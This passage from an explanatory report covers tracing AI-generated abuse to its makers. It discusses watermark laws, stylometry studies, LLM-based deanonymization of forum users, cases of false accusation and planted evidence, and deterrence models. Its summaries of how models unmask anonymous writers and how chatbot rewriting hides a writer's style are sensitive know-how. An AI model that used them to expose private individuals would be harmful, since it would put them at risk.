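The requirement in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the least useful for attribution, because a mark could comply without naming the provider. It covers text, except very short passages, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication. Anthropic puts a text watermark, a version of SynthID, in every Claude model launched on or after 2 August, and adds signed metadata to some types of file. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says customers can't turn the watermark off.

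California's law requires more detail but covers only images, video and audio, and only providers with more than a million monthly users. The unique identifier it requires could lead to an account if the provider's logs connect the two. The provider must also offer a free detection tool, but the tool can't reveal personal information found in the metadata. A victim could use the tool to learn which company to approach, and might then need a court order to get the user's name.

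China's rules make it easier to trace marked content to a person. The metadata includes the provider's name and a number for the content, and separate rules require providers of image and voice generators to verify their users' real identities. If a provider has recorded which account received a numbered image, it may be able to give the authorities a verified name. Users can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

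India's labelling rules also require platforms to warn users that, where the law allows, a victim who complains may learn the identity of the person who broke the rules. The mark only has to identify the service that made or altered the content, so the service would need its own records to find the user.

These duties are most useful when the company that made the content is willing to follow them. A nudify vendor that hides its ownership has little reason to add an identifier that could help a victim. Some of the laws also try to stop others from removing marks. China prohibits maliciously removing or forging them, and India bars platforms that offer AI tools from letting users remove the required labels or metadata.

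From 1 January 2027, California will also prohibit online platforms with more than two million monthly users from knowingly stripping provenance data from uploaded files if the data meets recognised standards. A smaller message board could still discard the metadata from an image like Elena's.

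## Identifying people by how they write

Text with no watermark or metadata may still contain evidence of who wrote it. Stylometry is a way to identify an author from measurable habits of writing or coding, such as how often they use commas. It doesn't require an AI company's cooperation, and it can sometimes lead directly to a person instead of an account. But researchers developed it on text that people wrote themselves, and it works much less well on text written by a chatbot.

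### How stylometry works

Suppose the person who posted Elena's image also left 40 comments on the same message board, and investigators want to compare those comments with the writing of the four students in the flat.

The investigators first choose features to measure. The best features differ between people but change little with the topic. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post by one of the researchers behind a large study, gives the example of "since" and "because", which are often interchangeable. Suppose one student chooses "since" 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. If the comments use "since" seven times and "because" three times, those choices are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, times more probable if the first student wrote the comments than if the second did. A real system measures hundreds or thousands of features, many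 of them related, so the investigators can't just multiply the ratios.

The second step is to build a profile of each student from writing known to be theirs. The profile can be a simple list of averages or a trained model. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the 15th *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

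The investigators then compare the comments with each profile and rank the four students by similarity. One student will always come first, so the investigators also need a minimum similarity below which they answer "none of these".

### Blogs and criminal forums

In the early 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used word frequencies to work out which of a few candidates had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tried the same kind of comparison with 100,000 blogs.

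Researchers removed three posts from a blog and used about 1,200 features of the writing to match them, as anonymous text, to the blog they came from. The correct blog ranked first in 20 per cent of cases and in the top 20 in 35 per cent. When the program could decline to answer, more than 80 per cent of its answers were correct, but it identified only about 10 per cent of the authors. Accuracy fell to about 12 per cent when the anonymous text came from a different blog by the same author.

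A change of format can reduce accuracy even more. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* reports 93 per cent accuracy in matching blog posts to 15 bloggers, but only 25 per cent when a standard method was trained on their blogs and tested on their tweets. A method designed for such changes reached 89 per cent. If the only known writing by Elena's four suspects is their coursework, comparing it with message-board comments could be similarly inaccurate.

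*Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) tested stylometry on leaked messages from four forums used by cybercriminals and spammers. For private messages, the method identified the writer 77 to 84 per cent of the time, from pools of 25 to 479 people. It did worse on public posts, which were shorter and more like advertisements. Accuracy was 60 to 72 per cent on three of the forums and 44 per cent on the fourth, where the pool was 1,459 people. Members who sold similar goods used similar product descriptions, which made them harder to tell apart. Removing these descriptions and adapting the features to forum slang improved accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent.

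Accuracy rose with the amount of known writing, up to about 4,500 words per person, and each test document had at least 500 words. Many forum members had written far less.

Afroz and colleagues also looked for people with more than one account. They compared all 24,310 possible pairs of 221 members of a German forum for trading stolen cards, then checked the 21 highest-scoring pairs by hand, using evidence such as shared contact numbers. Thirteen pairs were true or probable matches, two were unclear, and six were false or probably false. One of the false matches was two business partners who appeared to share their accounts. Another member created extra identities to sell, so even a correct match may not show who uses the accounts now.

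### Program code

Programmers have habits too, such as writing long functions or putting one condition inside another. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, measured these with a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. They also measured word choice and layout, for a total of up to 120,000 features, most of which turned out to be unnecessary.

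The code samples came from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Each programmer had nine files, averaging about 70 lines each. The method identified the author about 95 per cent of the time among 250 contestants who had solved the same nine problems, and about 93 per cent of the time among 1,600 contestants from different years.

These were closed tests, in which the author was always one of the candidates. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested a "none of these" option using 300 decision trees, simple classifiers that each vote for one of 30 programmers. They rejected any result in which the winner had less than 15 per cent of the votes. This rejected all 420 files by 30 programmers outside that group. The highest share for any of those files was 14.7 per cent, or 44 votes, and one more vote would have produced a false match.

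Another test checked whether a particular suspect had written some code. It correctly attributed all of the suspect's code, but it also attributed about 18 per cent of an outsider's files to the suspect. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.6, which would raise a 25 per cent probability that the suspect wrote the code to about 65 per cent.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say they did not study forensic use directly, and real cases are likely to be harder. Contest entries have one author and no house style, while a nudify site may consist mostly of free software that several people have edited. Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Pastrana and colleagues note in *Towards Improving Code Stylometry Analysis in Underground Forums* (2022) that existing methods work poorly on the short or incomplete code fragments that people post on underground forums.

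### Prompts

Users usually write their own prompts, even if they don't write the answers. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Half the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters. Given a single prompt, the best system picked the user who wrote it out of about 830 users 64 per cent of the time.

It did much worse when the writer might not be among the candidates. When set to wrongly accept 1 per cent of outsiders' prompts, the best version accepted only about 17 per cent of genuine ones. An AI company searching for a banned user among its new customers faces this harder problem.

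The 64 per cent figure may also depend heavily on subject matter. The system relied mainly on words and pairs of words, so it could recognise someone who always asked about the same video game. Ten measures of style alone, such as sentence length and punctuation, identified only 25 per cent of users. The researchers also had to treat each internet address as one user, although several people can share an address.

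### What language models changed

Language models can pick out facts in ordinary posts that might identify the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all the rest. So 90 per cent of its answers were right (its precision), and it correctly identified 67 per cent of all the users (its recall). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

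A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised each person's details, and software found the 100 most similar accounts. Another model chose the best candidate, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of matches were correct, this method found 45 per cent of the owners' accounts. An older method adapted to the same task found 0.1 per cent.

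People who link their accounts may reveal more about themselves than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues also split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles with a one-year gap between them. At 99 per cent precision, the method matched about a third of the users from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

One of their results could give investigators too much confidence. They estimate that a version of the method could still identify 9 per cent of matchable users at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match in the pool. To reach that precision, the method could wrongly name somebody for only about one in a million of the people with no match. But the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then only about 1.5 per cent of the names it gave would be right.

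These methods depend mainly on what people say about themselves, such as that they work at a hospital in Leeds, grew up in Porto and keep bees. They depend less on style, such as a habit of writing "alot" or leaving out commas. Personal details are often more useful than style because investigators can check them against other records and estimate how many people fit. Investigators appear to have used such details to identify the dark web administrator in the ChatGPT warrant case.

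Newer models can sometimes name an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

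The reviews came from 3,342 people, according to a Chinese news report, 一水's *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (2026). Other models did worse, with GPT-6.1 Sol getting 22 per cent right and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 per cent. Fable 5.2 scored 56 per cent on another 398 private reviews from different conferences. A review also reveals what its author knows about, so the models probably used content as well as style.

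Desai and colleagues found that how accurately a model identifies a writer depends on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Asking a model how familiar it is with someone helps predict whether it can recognise their work. Semafor reported in *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Many operators of abusive services may be in that position.

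A model can sometimes identify a writer from unpublished text, but when it is wrong, it may name another real person. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) reports that a friend got the same result on another computer, and that the model also recognised her fiction and a student progress report. But Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* recounts that, given 125 words of one of the drafts, a political column, ChatGPT named Matthew Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, both well-known writers who had nothing to do with it.

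A model's guess is also hard for others to check. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes giving the model measurements such as average word length along with the texts. Another expert can recalculate those measurements, but the model's judgement of what they mean is still hard to test.

### When a chatbot does the writing

Text from a chatbot has the model's characteristic vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right developer for 98 per cent of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An investigator may be able to use this to work out which company to ask for records, but that company could have hundreds of millions of users whose chatbot text has the same characteristics.

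Even when a person writes the first draft, a chatbot can remove much of their style. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained software to recognise authors from their original writing, then tested it on other messages before and after a small language model had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. The table gives the results for LUAR, a neural network designed to recognise authors:

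| Type of writing | Authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15% |
| Work email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71% | 70% |

The journalists remained identifiable because each covered a particular subject, and rewriting an article didn't change what it was about. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini reduced accuracy on the blogs and emails by similar amounts. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect.

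The software identified all 20 bloggers when it had eight original posts from each, but when a chatbot had rewritten the posts, accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent even as more text was added. That is still ten times better than chance, so some evidence of the author survives. An investigator might do better by comparing the rewritten posts with other chatbot-assisted writing by each suspect, but Malik and Awan trained their software only on original posts.

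People can also disguise their style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) confirmed that this makes authors harder to identify, but found that an earlier study had probably overstated the effect.

If a chatbot wrote the whole text, the user's writing habits are most likely to survive in what the user contributed. The prompts are the best source, if the AI company still has them. *Claude knows who you are*, a post by a little-known blogger, reports that Claude identified him from his standing instructions to the chatbot, even after he removed his location and some of his most distinctive preferences. This is one person's test, and people whose tests failed had less reason to write about them.

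Investigators who don't have the prompts can look for sentences the user added or changed, mistakes that recur in those sentences, and an unusual choice of subject. These clues are usually too few for statistical stylometry, but an odd mistake or a private fact can still be a useful lead.

### Two advertisements from the same chatbot

Suppose two nudify sites have advertisements with the same cheerful tone, sentence rhythm and heavy use of dashes. An investigator wants to know whether the sites have the same vendor and, before looking at the advertisements, puts the probability at 1 per cent.

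Suppose a stylometry program reports a match for 90 per cent of pairs of advertisements from the same vendor, and for 1 per cent of pairs from different vendors who write their own advertisements. The likelihood ratio is 90, so a match raises the probability that two advertisements share a vendor from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent.

Now suppose both vendors used the same chatbot, and the program matches 60 per cent of such pairs even when the vendors are unrelated, because it is mostly recognising the chatbot's style. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and a match raises the probability only from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

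The investigator could test for this by asking the same chatbot to advertise several ordinary photo-editing apps. If those texts resemble the two advertisements as closely as the two resemble each other, the shared style is almost no evidence of a common vendor. The advertisements' short length is also a problem. If each has 100 words, the investigator would need 45 from one vendor to reach the 4,500 words at which accuracy levelled off in the forum study, and much of that text would be prices and product descriptions.

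The investigator should therefore set the style aside and look for details the chatbot is unlikely to have supplied. Suppose both advertisements offer "47 free credits" and misspell the name of the same payment service. Two vendors are unlikely to do this independently, but one could have copied the other, or an affiliate could have used the same text for both. The investigator should then check whether the sites also share a private email address or a payment account. If the chatbot's developer still has the prompts, its records might show whether both advertisements came from one account.

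### What courts have accepted

In most cases of AI misuse, stylometry can only suggest where to look. The investigator rarely has a complete list of suspects, the texts are often short, and a chatbot may have written them. Stylometry can support an accusation when other evidence has already narrowed the suspects to a few people, the investigator has plenty of comparable writing by each, and someone has measured its error rate on similar texts. Even then, it needs support from another kind of evidence.

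Courts have sometimes let juries hear evidence about writing style when there were few possible authors. In England, a jury convicted David Hodgson in 2008 of murdering Jenny Nicholl. Part of the evidence was a linguist's opinion, based on comparing only the two of them, that text messages sent from her phone after she disappeared were closer to Hodgson's style than to hers.

Courts can limit what an expert may say when a method's error rate is unknown, the problem raised in the Sterlingov case. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI analyst describe similarities between disputed documents and the defendant's known writing, but not say who had written the disputed documents. The government could not give an error rate or say how much text the method needed.

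Police need less evidence for a search than for a conviction. Ted Kaczynski's brother noticed that the Unabomber's manifesto resembled Ted's earlier writing, and in 1996 the FBI used the similarities to help obtain a warrant to search Ted's cabin in Montana. Agents found a finished bomb and a copy of the manifesto there, evidence that connected him to the attacks far more directly than his writing did.

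## False accusations and planted evidence

Any of these traces can lead investigators to the wrong person, or to the right person for something that never happened. The main kinds of mistake are:

| Kind of mistake | How it happens | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance match | An innocent person happens to share the culprit's trace | Researchers have found false matches in tests, but no public accusation of AI misuse seems to have gone wrong in this way |
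| Right account, wrong person | Somebody other than the account holder gave the instruction | Stolen keys have made innocent customers' accounts look abusive, but there seems to be no case of an accuser publicly naming one of those customers |
| Right website, wrong owner | The site gives the name or address of a business that doesn't run it | ClothOff gave the address of a YouTube channel's office in Buenos Aires |
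| Authentic content taken for AI-made | Somebody wrongly concludes that a real image is fake | The Pennsylvania cheerleading case |
| Planted evidence | Somebody creates a trace to make another person look responsible | The Pikesville recording and the Olympic Destroyer attack |

Chance matches and misread accounts may be more common than the public record suggests. Police who realise they have the wrong suspect rarely announce it, and an AI company that bans the wrong customer may never find out.

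### The Pennsylvania cheerleading case

In July 2020, Raffaella Spone, a mother in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, began sending anonymous messages about three members of her daughter's cheerleading gym. According to a later court ruling, *Spone v. Reiss* (Scott, 2024), she posed as a "concerned parent" and accused the girls of drinking, vaping and posting revealing photos. Some messages included pictures or video.

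One girl's mother told the police that the images were deepfakes. Two officers repeated this claim in the sworn statements they used to get a search warrant and then to charge Spone, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss* (Chung, 2025). On 15 March 2021, the district attorney, Matthew Weintraub, presented the claim as fact at a press conference.

The police had good evidence that Spone had sent the messages, because they had traced the anonymous numbers to her address, but they had very little evidence that anyone had altered the images. Gizmodo reports that one of the officers, Matthew Reiss, said he had relied on his "naked eye" to judge a video of a girl vaping. He later testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes.

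Suppose an untrained viewer calls 60 per cent of altered videos fake, but also 40 per cent of genuine ones. When that viewer calls a video fake, the judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If there was a 10 per cent chance beforehand that the video was fake, the judgement would raise it to only about 14 per cent. The girl's denial was also weak evidence. Vaping could have lost her a place on the team, so she had a reason to call the video fake even if it was genuine.

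Four days after the press conference, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder explained publicly why the video was probably real. For example, a hand and a cloud of smoke passed in front of the girl's face, which would have been hard to fake in 2021. According to court documents that Gizmodo obtained, a teammate who was there when a friend filmed the video had already told the district attorney's office that it was genuine.

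On 12 May, Sports Illustrated's *The Mother of All Deepfakes* (2021) was still reporting the prosecutors' claim that Spone had used deepfake technology. At a preliminary hearing two days later, prosecutors took what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) called "a significant step back" from that claim. They dropped the cyber harassment charges on the first day of her trial in March 2022.

The jury convicted Spone of three counts of harassment for sending the anonymous messages, and she received three years' probation. The trial showed that the images were real, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022). The police had therefore identified the right sender but wrongly accused her of faking the images. Their good evidence about the messages may have made the deepfake claim seem more credible than it was.

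### The Pikesville recording

In the Pikesville case, many people believed a fake recording was real. On the evening of 16 January 2024, three employees of Pikesville High School in Maryland received an email with an audio clip in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The clip was spreading on social media about half an hour later, Price (2024) reported in the *Baltimore Sun*. The school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the clip and was one of the three recipients.

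The voice sounded like Eiswert's, which was good evidence that the speaker wasn't another member of staff. But a good clone would also sound like him, so the resemblance did little to distinguish a genuine recording from a cloned voice (the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

When the clip began circulating, Eiswert told detectives he thought somebody had made it with AI and that he suspected Darien. The two had discussed not renewing Darien's contract. The school system removed Eiswert anyway, and he received threats. K-12 Dive reports that Eiswert later alleged in a lawsuit that his union had told the district that forensic experts found the clip deceptively compiled and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools".

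Detectives spent two months getting records from Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. They traced the email account to an internet connection in the name of Darien's grandmother, so an investigator who stopped there could have named the wrong family member. But the account's recovery phone number belonged to Darien. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* reports that he had denied knowing "TJ Foust", the name on the account.

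Some of the early evidence was much weaker. CBS News' *School principal was framed using AI-generated racist rant, police say* reports that investigators cited Darien's searches for OpenAI tools on the school's network. Many teachers were trying ChatGPT that winter, and Darien turned out to have used a voice-cloning website to make the recording.

Two audio experts concluded that someone had manipulated the clip, and one found traces of AI-generated content. Their findings supported Eiswert's account but couldn't show who made the clip.

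Police arrested Darien in April 2024, more than three months after the clip appeared. They had a warrant for his phone but couldn't unlock it for nine months. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that investigators eventually found he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to the website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. This was far stronger evidence than an interest in chatbots, because few people could have had that recording.

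In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, which meant he didn't admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors could prove their case. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

### How analysts saw through Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, a malicious program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found what seemed to be an excellent clue in its file-wiping component, a record called a Rich header. Microsoft's programming tools automatically add this header to a program to list the tools and versions that built it.

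The header was identical to one in an earlier program by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as calling this a "100% match" with Lazarus and saying the header matched no other file the company knew of.

A coincidence was therefore very unlikely, but the possibility of forgery limits how strongly a match like this can count as evidence, as it does with watermarks. If one in 50 unrelated authors would copy the header on purpose, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than about 50.

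Kaspersky's researchers checked whether the header matched the rest of the program. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produced. The researchers concluded on Securelist, the company's research site, that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

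They also found another version of the wiper, which the attackers seem to have built in a hurry shortly after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang. Its header looked genuine, probably because the attackers had forgotten to fake it.

The forgery made Lazarus a much less likely culprit, but it didn't show who was responsible. In principle, Lazarus could have planted a clumsy clue against itself so that analysts would rule the group out. According to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky also found possible signs of a Russian group, while another company, Intezer, found links to China.

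Some analysts had been careful from the start. On 14 February, the security company Recorded Future published *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), which named no culprit and warned that the mixture of code similarities might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers. Kaspersky's team had noticed the Lazarus match the day before but didn't announce it, because it seemed "too good to be true". In October 2020, the British government blamed Russia, as CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records.

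Investigators of AI misuse can check suspicious clues against records that are harder to fake. If a nudify site's code contains a rival vendor's analytics identifier, they can check payment records to see whether the rival also collected the site's money. The site's operator would find those records much harder to edit than the site's own web page. Similarly, investigators can compare a user's watermark, which somebody may have forged, with the AI company's logs.

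### Wrongful bans and automated reports

An accuser can also identify the right account, person and image but still be wrong about whether there was any abuse. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically saved them to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". Google rejected his appeal, according to Gizmodo.

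Police investigated the father, whom the *New York Times* identified only as Mark, for nearly ten months and decided that no crime had occurred. He still couldn't get the account back. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* says he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, along with his phone plan. Koffel Law, an American law firm, describes a similar case in which Houston police cleared another father.

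The photographs were real, but companies can use the same kind of process to report AI-generated abuse. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). These totals don't show how many of the account holders were innocent, but if one in 1,000 were, that would be about 270 people.

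Automated reports also help police find real offenders. In April 2021, one led detectives to Reiss, the officer who had judged the cheerleading video by eye. Gizmodo reports that he later pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse images.

Google's *Your account is disabled* tells users how to appeal, but the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans. Suppose an AI company bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 of the owners appeal, and 200 get their accounts back, which is 5 per cent of appeals and 0.2 per cent of bans. Some innocent users won't have appealed, and reviewers may have repeated the original mistake in rejecting others' appeals, so a ban like Mark's would be counted as correct.

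The company could better estimate how many bans were mistaken by asking independent reviewers to examine 1,000 chosen at random. If they found 20 mistakes, about 2,000 of the 100,000 bans would probably be wrong, ten times the number reversed on appeal.

### When nobody names the culprit

Failing to identify anyone can also harm an innocent person. Fortune (2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Louisiana who went to her school counsellor because AI-made nude images of her and other girls were circulating. The principal doubted that the images existed and later told a disciplinary hearing, "Kids lie a lot." The school expelled the girl after a fight on the school bus with a boy the girls had accused. The sheriff's department later charged two boys over the images.

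Officials in Pennsylvania believed a false claim that real images were fake, while a Louisiana school doubted a true report of fake images. Both could have relied less on their opinion of the teenagers and more on evidence from the devices. At the hearing, the Louisiana girl's lawyer asked why a sheriff's deputy hadn't checked the accused boy's phone. Spone alleges in her lawsuit that the police let a complainant's phone be destroyed before her expert could examine it.

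Investigators can often protect a victim before they know whom to blame. For example, a school can keep the accused student off the victim's bus while it looks into the complaint. Preserving a suspect's records is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above W/(W + M), where W is the harm of preserving an innocent person's records and M is the harm of losing a guilty person's. If W is one-hundredth of M, the threshold is about 1 per cent. In Elena's case, each of the four students has a 25 per cent chance of being responsible before the other evidence is considered, so investigators should preserve all four students' records. Naming one of them would require a much higher probability, because naming an innocent student does far more harm than preserving their records.

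### Safeguards

Independent replication helps most when the second team uses different evidence. Any laboratory that compared the headers of Olympic Destroyer and the Lazarus file would have found the same perfect match, so ten laboratories would have been no more reliable than one. Researchers recognized the forgery when they examined the rest of the program. News reports that repeat an accusation add even less. According to Spone's complaint, more than 6,000 articles linked her to deepfakes, but many probably relied on what officials and her accusers had said.

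The accused should have a chance to reply before anyone publishes their name. Eiswert's denial alone proved little, but he also named a suspect and a motive, which detectives could check. Investigators should also talk to other witnesses. In Spone's case, the teammate and her mother say that the police didn't contact them before the press conference. Warning a suspect gives them time to delete files, so investigators should secure the records first.

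Letting an accused person reply is of little use if nobody will reconsider the decision. Google could have reversed its decision after the police cleared Mark, but it didn't. An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and who can consider new evidence.

Accusers should also disclose their methods. If Weintraub had told reporters that the deepfake claim was based on a complaint and an untrained officer's visual inspection, they would have had good reason to doubt it. Kaspersky published the headers and identified the files it had compared, so other researchers could repeat its test. Releasing a video of a teenager would be harder to justify, but prosecutors could show it to an independent expert in private.

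Disclosure can't stop a mistake from spreading if officials ignore the response. Ajder published his doubts within four days of the press conference, but prosecutors took two months to back down.

Anyone who makes a false accusation should correct it wherever they made it and say exactly which part was wrong. In Spone's case, for example, a fair correction would be that she didn't make deepfakes but did send the harassing messages. Bellingcat added the Estonian company owner's denial to its article on ClothOff, where new readers will see it.

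The courts may not provide a remedy. Spone sued the officers and Weintraub, but in March 2025 the appeal court upheld the dismissal of her case. As Chung explains, damage to reputation alone isn't enough for a claim under the US Constitution. The court left her free to seek permission to rewrite her claim that officials had fabricated evidence. That claim requires proof that they knew the evidence was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but her lawyer had conceded the misconduct didn't appear intentional, according to Courthouse News' *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case* (2025).

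Eiswert sued the school system and Darien, alleging that the system had refused to correct the record. The Baltimore Banner reported that they settled on undisclosed terms, and he is now principal of another school. Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal mentioned in the fake conversation, has also sued. According to the Banner, she says that people called for her resignation and that the top search results for her name still refer to the clip.

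## Does identification deter?

People who publish the names of operators often hope to discourage others too. This assumes that operators expect to be identified, that being identified would harm them more than they gain from operating, and that nobody else takes over the customers of an operator who stops.

The size of the gain matters as much as the risk. Suppose one of the four students in Elena's case values a fake image at £20 and would lose the equivalent of £5,000 if caught. A chance of being caught above 0.4 per cent is enough to stop him. A vendor who expects to earn £500,000, and to lose £300,000 if identified, will carry on even if identification is certain.

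False accusations weaken deterrence. If the student has a 30 per cent chance of being accused when he made the image and a 10 per cent chance when he did nothing, making it raises his risk by only 20 percentage points.

### When better attribution backfires

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a model of cyberwar around this difference. Several possible attackers face one defender. At most one gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of the code. The signal may point to the wrong attacker, miss an attack or report one that never happened.

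The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Punishing an innocent attacker costs her 1, and *y* is the benefit of punishing, so she retaliates if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. With a benefit of 0.25, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure. Punishment also costs an attacker 1, and he attacks if:

**gain from attacking > P(punished if he attacks) − P(punished if nobody attacks)**

Attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. When one attacks more often, the defender suspects him more, and the others less, whenever there are signs of an attack. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. Attackers also have a reason to imitate someone already notorious, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did when they copied part of a North Korean group's program.

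In this model, some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence and others can weaken it:

| Change | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | Each alarm is better evidence of a real attack |
| Detecting missed attacks that clearly point to the right attacker | Stronger | He faces more punishment, and nobody else's guilt becomes less clear |
| Detecting more attacks while identifying attackers as accurately as before | Stronger | A larger share of alarms are real |
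| No longer detecting attacks that the defender can't pin on the right attacker | Stronger | These attacks stop confusing the evidence against others |
| Detecting more attacks that look like somebody else's | Can be weaker | The evidence against that other attacker becomes less reliable |
| More certainty about attacks the defender would already punish | Can be weaker | An attack without the extra evidence looks more like a false alarm |

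Detecting fewer attacks could improve deterrence. In 1998, the US Defense Department attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. If mistakes like this make the United States hesitate after a real Iraqi attack, the country might deter Iraq better by not detecting the teenagers at all. This argument covers only deterrence, and victims still need to know about an intrusion to repair the damage.

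Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger of detecting attacks without identifying the attacker with an example about Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Its figures also fit an AI company and two resellers, A and B, who have the same number of opportunities to misuse its service. A takes 80 per cent of them and B takes 50 per cent. The company detects two thirds of each reseller's misuse. All the misuse it detects from A comes from a server in Singapore. Half of what it detects from B comes from the same server, and half from a server in Oslo.

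Misuse from Singapore is 76 per cent likely to be A's, and misuse from Oslo is certainly B's. The company closes a reseller's accounts when it is more than 75 per cent sure that the reseller is responsible, so it closes A's accounts in the first case and B's in the second.

The company then learns to detect misuse by A that it had been missing, which also comes from Oslo. The probability that B is responsible for misuse from Oslo falls from 100 per cent to 38 per cent, so the company stops acting on it. B no longer faces any punishment and takes every opportunity for misuse. B's additional misuse lowers the probability that A is responsible for misuse from the Singapore server to 62 per cent. The company stops acting on that too, and A also takes every opportunity.

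More certainty can backfire even with only one attacker. Suppose an alarm goes off in 75 per cent of North Korean attacks and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack, so it is three times as likely during an attack. With the payoffs that Baliga and colleagues choose, North Korea attacks at 25 per cent of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the snippet is then only twice as likely during an attack as when there is none, so the United States retaliates less often after one, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33 per cent.

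These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is, and that the defender decides what to do after each signal. If she can instead commit to a policy in advance, every attacker attacks less often. The best policy is tougher after some signals but may be more lenient after ambiguous ones.

Giving the defender the option of a milder punishment can also weaken deterrence, because she may use it instead of a harsher one. For example, an AI company that can quietly close accounts may sue less often. Adding a harsher option always strengthens deterrence in the model. But the model counts harm to an innocent person only as a loss to the defender, so this result doesn't by itself justify harsher punishments.

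The model also has a fixed set of attackers, and stopping one doesn't make attacking more profitable for the others. But vendors compete for customers, so closing one site may help its rivals.

### Measured effects on attack-for-hire websites

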